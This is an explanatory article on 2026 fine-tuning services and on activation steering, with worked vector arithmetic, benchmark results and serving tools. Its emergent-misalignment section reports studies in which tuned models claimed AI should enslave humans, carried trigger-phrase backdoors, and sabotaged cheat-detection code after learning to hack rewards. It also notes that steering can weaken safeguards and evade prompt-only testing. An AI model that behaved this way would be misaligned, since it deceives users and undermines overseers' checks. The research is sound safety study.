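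Anthropic's customers have been able to fine-tune only one model, Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock. In mid-2026 it was still the only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which listed it for one region, Oregon. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives 10 September 2026 as the model's last day there. Customers probably lost the ability to start new jobs by about March, because AWS's *Model lifecycle* does not allow new jobs once a model enters its "Legacy" stage, which lasts at least six months for Claude 3 Haiku. The table still listed the model after that, and Sawers named it in May as an alternative to OpenAI's service.

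| Provider | Closed models open to tuning | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, for existing customers until 6 January 2027 | GPT-6.2: no |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4: none announced |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | None since Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2: none announced |
| Amazon | Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite | |

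The table covers public offers. A large customer may have a private arrangement that no documentation mentions.

### Cost and better prompting

In an email that Sawers quotes, OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It said that prompting was now "cheaper and faster" and that fewer uses required fine-tuning.

Google charges 1.5 times the base price to run a tuned Gemini 3 model. Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens, plus 4,000 tokens of examples that tuning would make unnecessary. If the examples are cached at a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 1,400 ordinary tokens with prompting and 1,500 with the tuned model, whose reply also costs 1.5 times as much. Without caching, the prompted input would cost as much as 5,000 tokens, and tuning would be much cheaper. Cheap caching has therefore removed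 much of the saving from fine-tuning, at least for customers who used it to shorten their prompts.

Better prompting can't be the whole explanation, because Google's models have improved too and Google has been adding tunable models. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, said that a small group of companies, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests. Sawers includes Voss's argument in an article for Tessl, which sells software for managing coding agents' context and so benefits if customers give up on training.

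Hosts have to keep every base model running for as long as they promise to serve the models that customers tuned from it, and old models take up hardware that new ones could use. One developer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI was short of computing capacity. The shift to reasoning models may also matter, because supervised tuning, the simplest service to offer, suits them less well, and reinforcement tuning requires the host to generate and score many responses for each prompt.

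The passages Sawers quotes don't mention safety, but a host has reason to worry about it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it, and the host may be blamed for what the tuned model does.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model in surprising ways that the user did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about AI, ethics or people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers.

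On eight selected questions, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The tuned model claimed that AI should enslave humans, for example, and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They chose the eight questions partly because the effect showed up well on them, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The effect was also weaker in most of the open-weight models they tried.

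In the study's controls, a model trained on secure code stayed aligned. So did one trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. This suggests that the misaligned model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would put a flaw in a user's program without saying so. Another model was trained on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it.

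Later work made the effect easier to produce and study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% in the earlier open-weight experiments. The effect appeared in a model with 0.5 billion weights. It also appeared in a larger model trained with a single rank-1 adapter, which detects one pattern in its input and changes its output along one direction.

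In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a direction in the affected models' activations that was also active on text from morally questionable characters. Pushing the activations along this direction made a model misaligned, and pushing them the other way reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. The team also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers.

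A badly written reward function could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. Asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, much as the security class had for insecure code.

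These results make a host's screening look weak. A moderation filter that checks examples one by one may pass a working program with a security flaw, and OpenAI's service did accept the 6,000 examples. A test of the finished model won't catch misbehaviour that depends on a trigger the tester doesn't know. But the host has access to the model's activations, while customers can only ask questions and read the answers, so the host could check whether a tuned model has moved along a direction like the one Wang and colleagues found.

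How often this happens to ordinary customers is unknown. The shop's polite letters don't resemble secretly flawed code, and most fine-tuning data probably contains no pattern of harming the user. The risk is more plausible for a company that trains on old sales calls in which its staff often misled customers.

### Services that tune open-weight models

Customers who leave OpenAI's service can still use a hosted training service if they accept an open-weight model. Amazon Bedrock supports supervised tuning for seven Llama models with up to 90 billion weights. It supports reinforcement tuning for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Bedrock also accepts fine-tuning requests in OpenAI's format, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for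 open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), so customers who move can keep much of their code.

SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training models, has a wider range. In March 2026 it added 12 open-weight models, from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which customers can tune with supervised tuning, DPO or reinforcement tuning (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). From January, then, customers who want to tune an OpenAI model through a public service will mostly have to use one whose weights OpenAI has released.

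The choice of methods is often broader too. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers both full fine-tuning and LoRA for models such as Llama 3.1. It also offers distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

Some services let customers design the training themselves. Tinker, which the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, splits a job into a few basic operations that compute the gradients for a batch of examples, update the adapter, sample text from the current version, and save it. The customer writes the program that calls these operations, can define its own loss from the log-probabilities of the tokens, and can download the finished adapter. The shop could therefore add its penalty for drifting from the original model on other requests. But Tinker computes the gradients on its own servers and doesn't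 return them, and a loss built from log-probabilities can't include activations.

Customers can also run this kind of service on their own machines. Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026) presents a program that does this and accepts the same commands as Tinker, with an example that teaches Google's open-weight model Gemma to write database queries. OpenRL supports only LoRA so far, but Google plans to add full fine-tuning. A customer who installs it has the base weights, the adapter and the activations on their own hardware.

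## What open weights add, and how activation steering works

Someone with the weights can read and change the model's activations while it writes a reply. They can also train the model towards any objective they can compute, and keep using the result whatever the developer later decides.

### Training on activations, and keeping a version

With the weights on its own machine, the shop could base its penalty for drifting from the original model on activations, which Tinker doesn't allow:

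loss = −log p(approved reply) + λ · ‖h(tuned) − h(original)‖²

The first term is the usual supervised loss. The second compares the two models' activations on requests unrelated to complaints. λ sets the weight on limiting drift relative to matching the shop's tone.

One common use of activations is training draft models for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This can make generation two to five times as fast. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that several newer draft models take the large model's activations as input, so training them requires a large collection of those activations, which a customer of a closed model can't get.

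A downloaded model also has no retirement date, since the weights on the shop's own disk will be the same in ten years. But the shop has to supply the hardware, and the model's flaws remain until the shop fixes them.

The hardware needed to run open-weight models has become easier to find. In May 2026 antirez, the creator of the Redis database, released a program that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on a personal machine with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory. The model fits because the program stores some weights at 2 bits and others at 8. Antirez reported using the model for serious work that would normally have gone to Claude or GPT, though it is weaker than the best closed models. The program's documentation, *DwarfStar 4*, describes the program as self-contained, so it doesn't depend on another company's software.

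The same access lets users remove a model's safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for another purpose can accidentally strengthen or weaken those safeguards.

### From recorded activations to a steering vector

Suppose the shop wants to make its replies more formal by steering. It writes pairs of texts that differ in tone but otherwise match as closely as possible. It runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, then averages the formal set and the informal set separately. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector:

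v = mean(h, formal) − mean(h, informal)

Here is the calculation with two pairs and activations of three numbers, where Llama 3.3 70B would have 8,192:

| | Formal | Informal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 4, 2) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Average | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |

So v = (1, 2, 0). In the third position, one pair differs by 1 and the other by −1. Those differences probably come from something other than tone, such as word choice, and averaging cancels them. In practice, two pairs would be far too few.

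When a complaint comes in, the software runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activations h with h + αv, and passes the result to the next layer. If h is (1, 2, 2), v is (1, 2, 0) and α is 0.5, the result is (1.5, 3, 2). The later layers compute from the changed numbers, so the next token is more likely to suit a formal letter. The software repeats the addition for each token the model generates. A negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction, so an α of −0.5 would give (0.5, 1, 2).

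The quality of v depends on the pairs. In *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, Ramp Labs isolated the concept of expense management by pairing a sentence about tracking receipts and categorising expenses with one about tracking workouts and categorising exercises. The sentences have the same structure, so subtracting their activations leaves mostly the difference in topic. Ramp Labs averaged the differences over about 70 such pairs for each concept.

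Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, suggests an even simpler recipe, which is to run a hundred prompts as they are, run them again with "respond tersely" added, and subtract one set of activations from the other. This needs no hand-written pairs, but it only works for behaviour that a prompt can already produce.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

The dot product h·v, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, measures how far an activation lies in the direction of v. In the example it is 8 for the formal average and 3 for the informal one. The complaint's activation (1, 2, 2) scores 5, and steering with α = 0.5 raises it to 7.5, close to typical formal text. With α = 2 it would be 15, far beyond anything the shop recorded. The later layers would then receive activations unlike those in training, which is probably one reason strong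 steering produces broken text.

Ramp Labs first tested steering at different layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 28 layers. Steering worked only in a narrow band of middle layers. Changing the early layers damaged grammar, and changing the late ones made the text less fluent without changing its topic much. When Ramp Labs steered too strongly towards "pizza", the model switched to Chinese mid-answer.

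Ramp Labs then moved to Google's larger Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and tried eight sets of layers at five strengths. It tested each combination on four concepts and eight prompts, and had a language model judge the 1,280 outputs. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column multiplies the number of steered layers by the strength, as a rough measure of the total steering.

| Steered layers | Strength | Unusable outputs | Layers × strength |
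|---|---|---|---|
| 5, spread from layer 23 to 47 | 0.75 | 0% | 3.8 |
| 12 in the middle | 0.75 | 13% | 9.0 |
| 13, middle to late | 0.55 | 57% | 7.2 |
| 12 late | 0.55 | 83% | 6.6 |
| 19, middle to late | 0.55 | 100% | 10.5 |
| All 38 candidates | 0.35 | 73% | 13.3 |

Steering fewer layers helped, but the results depend on the depth of the steered layers as well as the total push. The 12 middle layers received a larger push than the 12 late ones, yet produced far fewer broken outputs.

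In Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, while the sixth attends to the whole text. The five spread-out layers are all of this sixth, long-range kind. Ramp Labs found that when it steered them, the concept shaped the argument of the answer, whereas steering the short-range layers tended to swap individual words. It chose those five layers as its default but warned that such a small sweep doesn't establish a general rule.

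The right strength also depends on the concept. Ramp Labs found that "marine biology" produced a longer vector than "absurdism", so the same multiplier could overwhelm the answer with one concept and barely affect it with the other. Dividing every vector by its length would remove that difference, but concepts can still vary in how easily they disrupt the text. Ramp Labs offers three preset strengths for each model, calibrated on a range of concepts. The middle preset is 0.75 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, so users can't assume that a setting that works on one model will work on another.

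### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Contrast pairs require the shop to know in advance which behaviour it wants. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of directions to choose from. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, also called a feature, and its f measures how active that feature is on the current token. The term b is a fixed offset. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing h accurately while keeping most of the f values at zero. Because only a few features are active at a time, many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as cooking terms.

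If b is zero and the autoencoder has learned a formality feature with direction (1, 2, 0) and a refund feature with direction (0, 0, 1), it can write the earlier activation (1, 2, 2) as 1 × (1, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1). Raising the formality feature from 1 to 1.5 gives (1.5, 3, 2), the same result as before. The steering formula is the same, but v is now a direction the autoencoder learned.

Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question, used a feature of this kind. The method takes more work and computation than contrast pairs because it requires collecting a very large number of activations and training the autoencoder before the first feature is available. After that, each new feature takes almost no extra work or computation.

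Developers usually have a language model name the features, but McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that these names are often unreliable. They used Goodfire's steering API, since discontinued, to search Llama 3.3 70B for features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. About half of the 26 features they found were more active on off-topic text, and about half showed the opposite pattern. A shop that boosts a feature because its label reads "formal register" should therefore compare replies with and without the boost.

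Steering sometimes works better at a different layer from the one the autoencoder was trained on. Goodfire trained its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B on layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues got better results by adding the autoencoder's directions at layer 33.

### What steering takes in practice

Ramp's Steer is a public demonstration in which visitors name a concept and chat with a model whose replies keep returning to it. Storing a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B takes only about 11 kilobytes (5,376 numbers at two bytes each), but keeping the 27-billion-weight model ready on a graphics processor (GPU) is expensive for an experimental project without revenue.

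Ramp Labs therefore starts the model only when someone needs it. Loading it from scratch took 60 to 120 seconds. Ramp Labs cut the wait to 5 to 12 seconds by saving a snapshot of the GPU's memory with the model already loaded. The server then only has to load the visitor's vector.

Steering the largest open models with features takes more work. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company prepared to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has about a trillion weights. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for three billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken about a year.

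Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is a program that runs a model for many requests at once. Such servers are fast partly because they mix tokens from different requests into one batch, cut long prompts into pieces and spread the model across several GPUs. This makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word, so Goodfire's version labeled the activations with their source text and position. It read them after the eight GPUs in each machine had combined their partial results, and copied them out in the background so that the model could keep running.

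Each machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten of them could finish the job in six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. The activations filled about 33 terabytes even after compression. The main obstacles for most organisations would be the engineering and the cost of training the autoencoder afterwards.

After training the autoencoder, Goodfire built steering on top of the same modified server, so it could turn features up or down while Kimi K2 Thinking was still writing its reasoning. This gives more direct control over the reasoning than a prompt does. Goodfire overstates the advantage when it says prompting generally changes a model's answer but not the reasoning before it, because reasoning tokens depend on the prompt like any others.

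### Support in vLLM and llama.cpp

Most people with open weights don't write their own inference software, so steering is much easier if the program they already use supports it. llama.cpp, which runs open-weight models on ordinary computers and servers, supports steering without modification. It comes with a tool called *cvector-generator* that makes a "control vector", the program's name for a steering vector. According to the tool's documentation, the user writes matching prompts, such as one that asks for an extremely happy character and one that asks for the opposite. By default, the tool uses principal component analysis to find the main direction along which the recorded differences vary. An option makes it take the mean instead, as in the worked example.

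The user adds the vector to the start-up command with a strength, such as 0.8, and a range of layers, such as 10 to 31. The manual Debian distributes for llama.cpp shows that users can load several vectors together. Release b8416 of llama.cpp extended the feature to the models that still lacked it.

vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, has no built-in steering. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, a presentation by IBM researchers at the machine learning conference ICML, list activation steering among the things that unmodified vLLM can't do. Nor do the release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, mention a steering feature. vLLM does accept LoRA adapters, so a company that has fine-tuned a model can serve it there without extra software.

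Since version 0.18.0, vLLM can also read out activations, which is half of what steering requires. It saves them only for the prompt, not the reply, mainly to train draft models. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the developers kept the feature separate from ordinary requests because activations are far too large to send back with every answer. For an 8-billion-weight model, the activations of four layers on an 8,000-token prompt take up 268 megabytes.

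Plugins can give vLLM users access to activations. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents one from IBM that can record activations or change them during a request. In Ko and Chen's test on the small model Phi-3 mini, steering took about 25 seconds with Hugging Face Transformers, the standard research library. On vLLM with the plugin, it took about 2.7 seconds, almost the same as vLLM without steering. *EasySteer* (2025), another framework that runs on vLLM, reports running 11.4 times as fast as repeng, an older steering tool.

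*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin that the UK government released as open source, can steer one customer's reply on a busy server without affecting another's. vLLM merges tokens from several requests into one batch, so the plugin reads the server's records of where each request starts and ends and adds the vector only to the matching rows. It runs on models up to Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model that the plugin's developers spread across four machines with four GPUs each. Reading activations from a smaller model was about 20% slower than running plain vLLM, but eight times as fast as using Transformers. The developers tuned the plugin on the same cluster where they ran the comparison, which may have favoured it.

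### When a model recovers from steering

Even when the steered text stays readable, the model may drift back to its original task. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by asking five open-weight models to explain everyday and school subjects while boosting a feature unrelated to the question. For each feature, they chose a steering strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Weaker steering had little effect, and much stronger steering produced repetition or nonsense.

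In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

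Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of the steered answers its last attempt was better than its first. In the four smaller Llama and Gemma models, fewer than 1% of steered answers improved this way. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Size might explain the gap, but the models also differ in architecture and training, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It also counted only recoveries made explicit in the text, so including silent ones would raise the figures.

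The effect also occurs without autoencoder features. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with contrast vectors built from Wikipedia text, the rate was 3.6%.

The restart seems to depend mostly on the text already written. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the same test. But the on-topic text already written explained only about half of how well the steered model wrote after a restart. Setting the 26 features from the earlier search to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, so they account for some of the recovery but not most of it.

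Prompting had a much larger effect. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. If a company combines steering with a strict system prompt, the two may therefore work against each other. This could weaken steering added for safety as easily as steering by an attacker.

For a shop that wants formal letters, the risk is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately chose features unrelated to the question, whereas making a reply about a broken kettle more formal doesn't change its subject.

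## How much users lose without steering

Users lose little without steering if a system prompt works just as well, for example at making letters formal. Researchers have compared the two methods on open-weight models, where anyone can try both. Prompting did much better in the first large comparison. Steering has since matched it on some tests, and the steering method that did most to narrow the difference imitates a prompt.

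### AxBench and its two tests

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 2. The researchers took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, they used 72 replies that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept and, for contrast, 72 ordinary replies from Gemma.

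The detection test measures how well a method can tell whether a text contains the concept. Its score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions for each concept while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

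score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that brings in the concept clearly (2) and follows the instruction (2) but reads awkwardly (1) scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method gets no credit for inserting the concept into incoherent text.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every steering method, used half of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept, and scored it on the other half. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the question.

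| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting a language model to rate the text detected concepts almost as well as the best method that reads activations. These concepts are visible in the text, so a user without access to activations loses very little. That wouldn't hold for something the text conceals, such as whether the model believes what it writes.

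In the steering test, the difference of averages, the method the shop used for its formality vector, scored about a quarter as high as a prompt. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but nearly the worst at steering.

Prompting also scored higher on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, at 1.07 against about 0.71, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting probably works even better on the much larger closed models. But the choice of concepts favoured prompting. Wu and colleagues note that the feature labels often describe single words rather than broader ideas, and a prompt can easily ask for a word.

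### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what a prompt does to the activations. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, for example to flatter the user. Then they ran the same reply through the model without the instruction and subtracted, token by token:

Δ(token) = h(with the instruction) − h(without it)

The result is the instruction's push on each token. It was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have turned flattering, and close to zero at many other tokens. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, so it also pushes tokens that a prompt would barely affect.

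Heyman and Vandeputte's method, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the strength vary with the token:

h → h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Suppose w = (0.5, 0, 0.25), b = −0.5, α = 1 and v is the formality vector (1, 2, 0) from before. For the activations (1, 2, 2), w·h is 1, so λ is 0.5 and the method adds (0.5, 1, 0). For (0, 1, 1), w·h is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5, so the method adds nothing.

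Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible. Heyman and Vandeputte first discarded replies in which the prompt had failed, so the steered model can outperform the prompted one. The table compares prompting with an ordinary difference-of-averages vector and with PSR applied at every layer. The trait scores are averages over three traits (evil, flattery and making things up), measured at the steering strength where the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

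| Test | Model | Prompting | Ordinary vector | PSR, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.871 |
| AxBench (0 to 2) | Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Traits (0 to 100) | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Traits (0 to 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Traits (0 to 100) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

PSR beat prompting in every row, but only its lead on Qwen was large. Its lead on Gemma 2 2B came with a drop in how well the answers fitted the question, from 1.76 to 1.43 out of 2.

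Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. On tasks such as answering in JSON or without commas, the best version of PSR followed 71.9% of the instructions on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as "exactly three sections", which a single direction can't represent. When these were excluded, PSR did better than prompting on all four models except Gemma 2 9B.

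Prompting and steering also work together. With a prompt and single-layer PSR combined, Gemma 2 9B followed 93.1% of the formatting instructions, with almost no loss of coherence. That is about seven percentage points more than with prompting alone, a gain that a customer of a closed model would miss on such a test.

A hosted fine-tuning service could give customers part of this. A rank-1 LoRA adapter has nearly the same form as PSR, since it also detects a pattern in the activations and adds a direction in proportion to it. But the host trains the adapter on replies, whereas the best PSR scores on AxBench came from training on activations. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the all-layer version on replies, it scored 0.690 and 0.827 on the two Gemma models, below prompting on both.

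### Side effects

In a newer evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods of pushing a model towards a concept, including PSR, prompting and fine-tuning. They ran the tests on the same two Gemma models in October 2026. Besides the target concept, they measured fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

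Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect and the damage. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish prompts, steering often still affected the concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A shop with customers in several countries would therefore have to test its formality vector in each language.

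In that evaluation, steering can still express a concept more strongly than a prompt can, if the user accepts the damage. Researchers may accept it, but a shop using a model to answer complaints probably wouldn't.

Some results for sparse autoencoders have also improved since AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in its full title that they can outperform simple baselines. It tunes the steering strength separately for each feature over 20 values, while prompting has nothing to tune and is scored on its average. This favours steering more than a single fixed strength would.

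### Internal states that no prompt produces

These benchmarks compare outputs, whereas Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) compared internal states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, they proved that, with probability one, no prompt can put a model into the same internal state as steering. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space, and the function here maps prompts to the activations they produce.

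A model has a fixed list of tokens and a maximum text length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, although enormous. Each prompt produces one point in activation space, so prompts can produce almost none of the points in that space. Suppose a tiny model accepted only three prompts, with activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 4). Adding the steering vector (0.5, 0.3) to the first gives (1.5, 2.3), which no prompt produces. Only two vectors, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), would turn the first point into one of the others.

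Counting isn't enough for a proof, because a real steering vector comes from the model's own activations and might be related to the gaps between the points. Mishra and colleagues therefore measure the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation h′ of some other prompt, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h′(Θ) − (h(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

If g is zero, the other prompt has reproduced the steered state. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, and Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which g isn't zero. The two states will therefore almost never match in a model with random starting weights, and earlier work shows that a finite number of training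 steps doesn't change this. Someone could still design a vector to force a match at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the rounding in real models, although the result also held in an experiment with a model stored at 4 bits. For a user who only writes prompts, the bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come.

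Their experiments used three small models with 0.5 to 1.2 billion weights. An existing algorithm can reconstruct a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered every prompt from natural activations, but with steered activations it found no match at the first token. The prompt with the closest natural activations was usually the original one, which produced the ordinary, unsteered answer.

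### The same behaviour by another route

The shop doesn't need matching activations, because its customers only read the letter. Many different activations lead to the same words. A model that always picks the most probable token will choose "sorry" over "regret" whether their logits are 2.0 and 1.0 or 2.6 and 0.3.

Mishra and colleagues found that prompting and steering can produce similar behaviour through different internal states. They put up to 64 worked examples of a behaviour in the prompt, and from about 32 examples the model began to behave much as it did under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples.

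Prompts that ask for the same behaviour in different words also produce different activations. Heyman and Vandeputte compared several instructions that ask for flattery. From the tenth layer of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, activations differed more between two such instructions than between an instruction and its PSR copy. If identical activations were the standard, rewording a prompt would count as a failure too. Akar (2026) found in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that an input text could reproduce the behaviour of an "answer in German" steering vector almost perfectly, although the loss depended on the concept.

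The theorem therefore matters little to a shop. It matters more to someone who tests models, because the fact that researchers can produce a behaviour by steering doesn't show that a customer could produce it with a prompt. A tester who can only write prompts may also miss things that steering would bring out, such as an ability the model withholds.

### Reversibility, strength, persistence and effort

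Output scores don't measure how convenient a method is. Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria. They rate prompting well on computing and data needs, composability, usability and reversibility, and mixed on reliability, generalisation to new settings and specificity (changing only the intended behaviour). Steering with contrast pairs rates better than prompting on reliability and specificity, and worse on composability and usability. Its good rating for specificity seems generous given the side effects that Yang and colleagues measured, although Ostermann and colleagues also cite a study in which steering lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by only 2% to 4%.

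| | Prompting | Fine-tuning with an adapter | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| To undo the change | Delete the instruction | Go back to the base model | Set the strength to zero |
| To make it slightly stronger | Reword and test again | Usually train again | Change one number |
| How long it lasts | While the instruction is in the text, and it can fade | As long as the tuned model runs | While the software keeps adding the vector |
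| What the user needs | Clear writing | Usually hundreds of examples and a training job | Access to activations, contrast pairs, and tests of layer and strength |

The three differ little in reversibility. Ostermann and colleagues rate full fine-tuning poorly on reversibility because it overwrites the weights, but customers of a hosted service can send their next request to the original model as long as the host still runs it.

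Users more clearly lose control over strength, because without steering they can only describe it in words instead of gradually raising a number. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) requested qualities such as formality on a scale of one to seven. It compared writing the level into the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7", with converting it into a steering coefficient between −10 and 10. A language model then rated the texts on the same scale. For 30 of 35 qualities, the ratings rose more steeply with the requested level under steering. With a prompt, the letters the shop requests at levels 2 and 6 may therefore come out more alike than it wants.

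A model that responds more sharply to steering doesn't always match the target more accurately, and only a narrow range of steering strengths is useful. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that users still find the right strength by trial and error. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that moderate strengths gave the best overall results and that steering worked less consistently for narrow, detailed targets than for broad ones. So steering can make a letter somewhat more formal, but it can't reliably impose the shop's exact house style.

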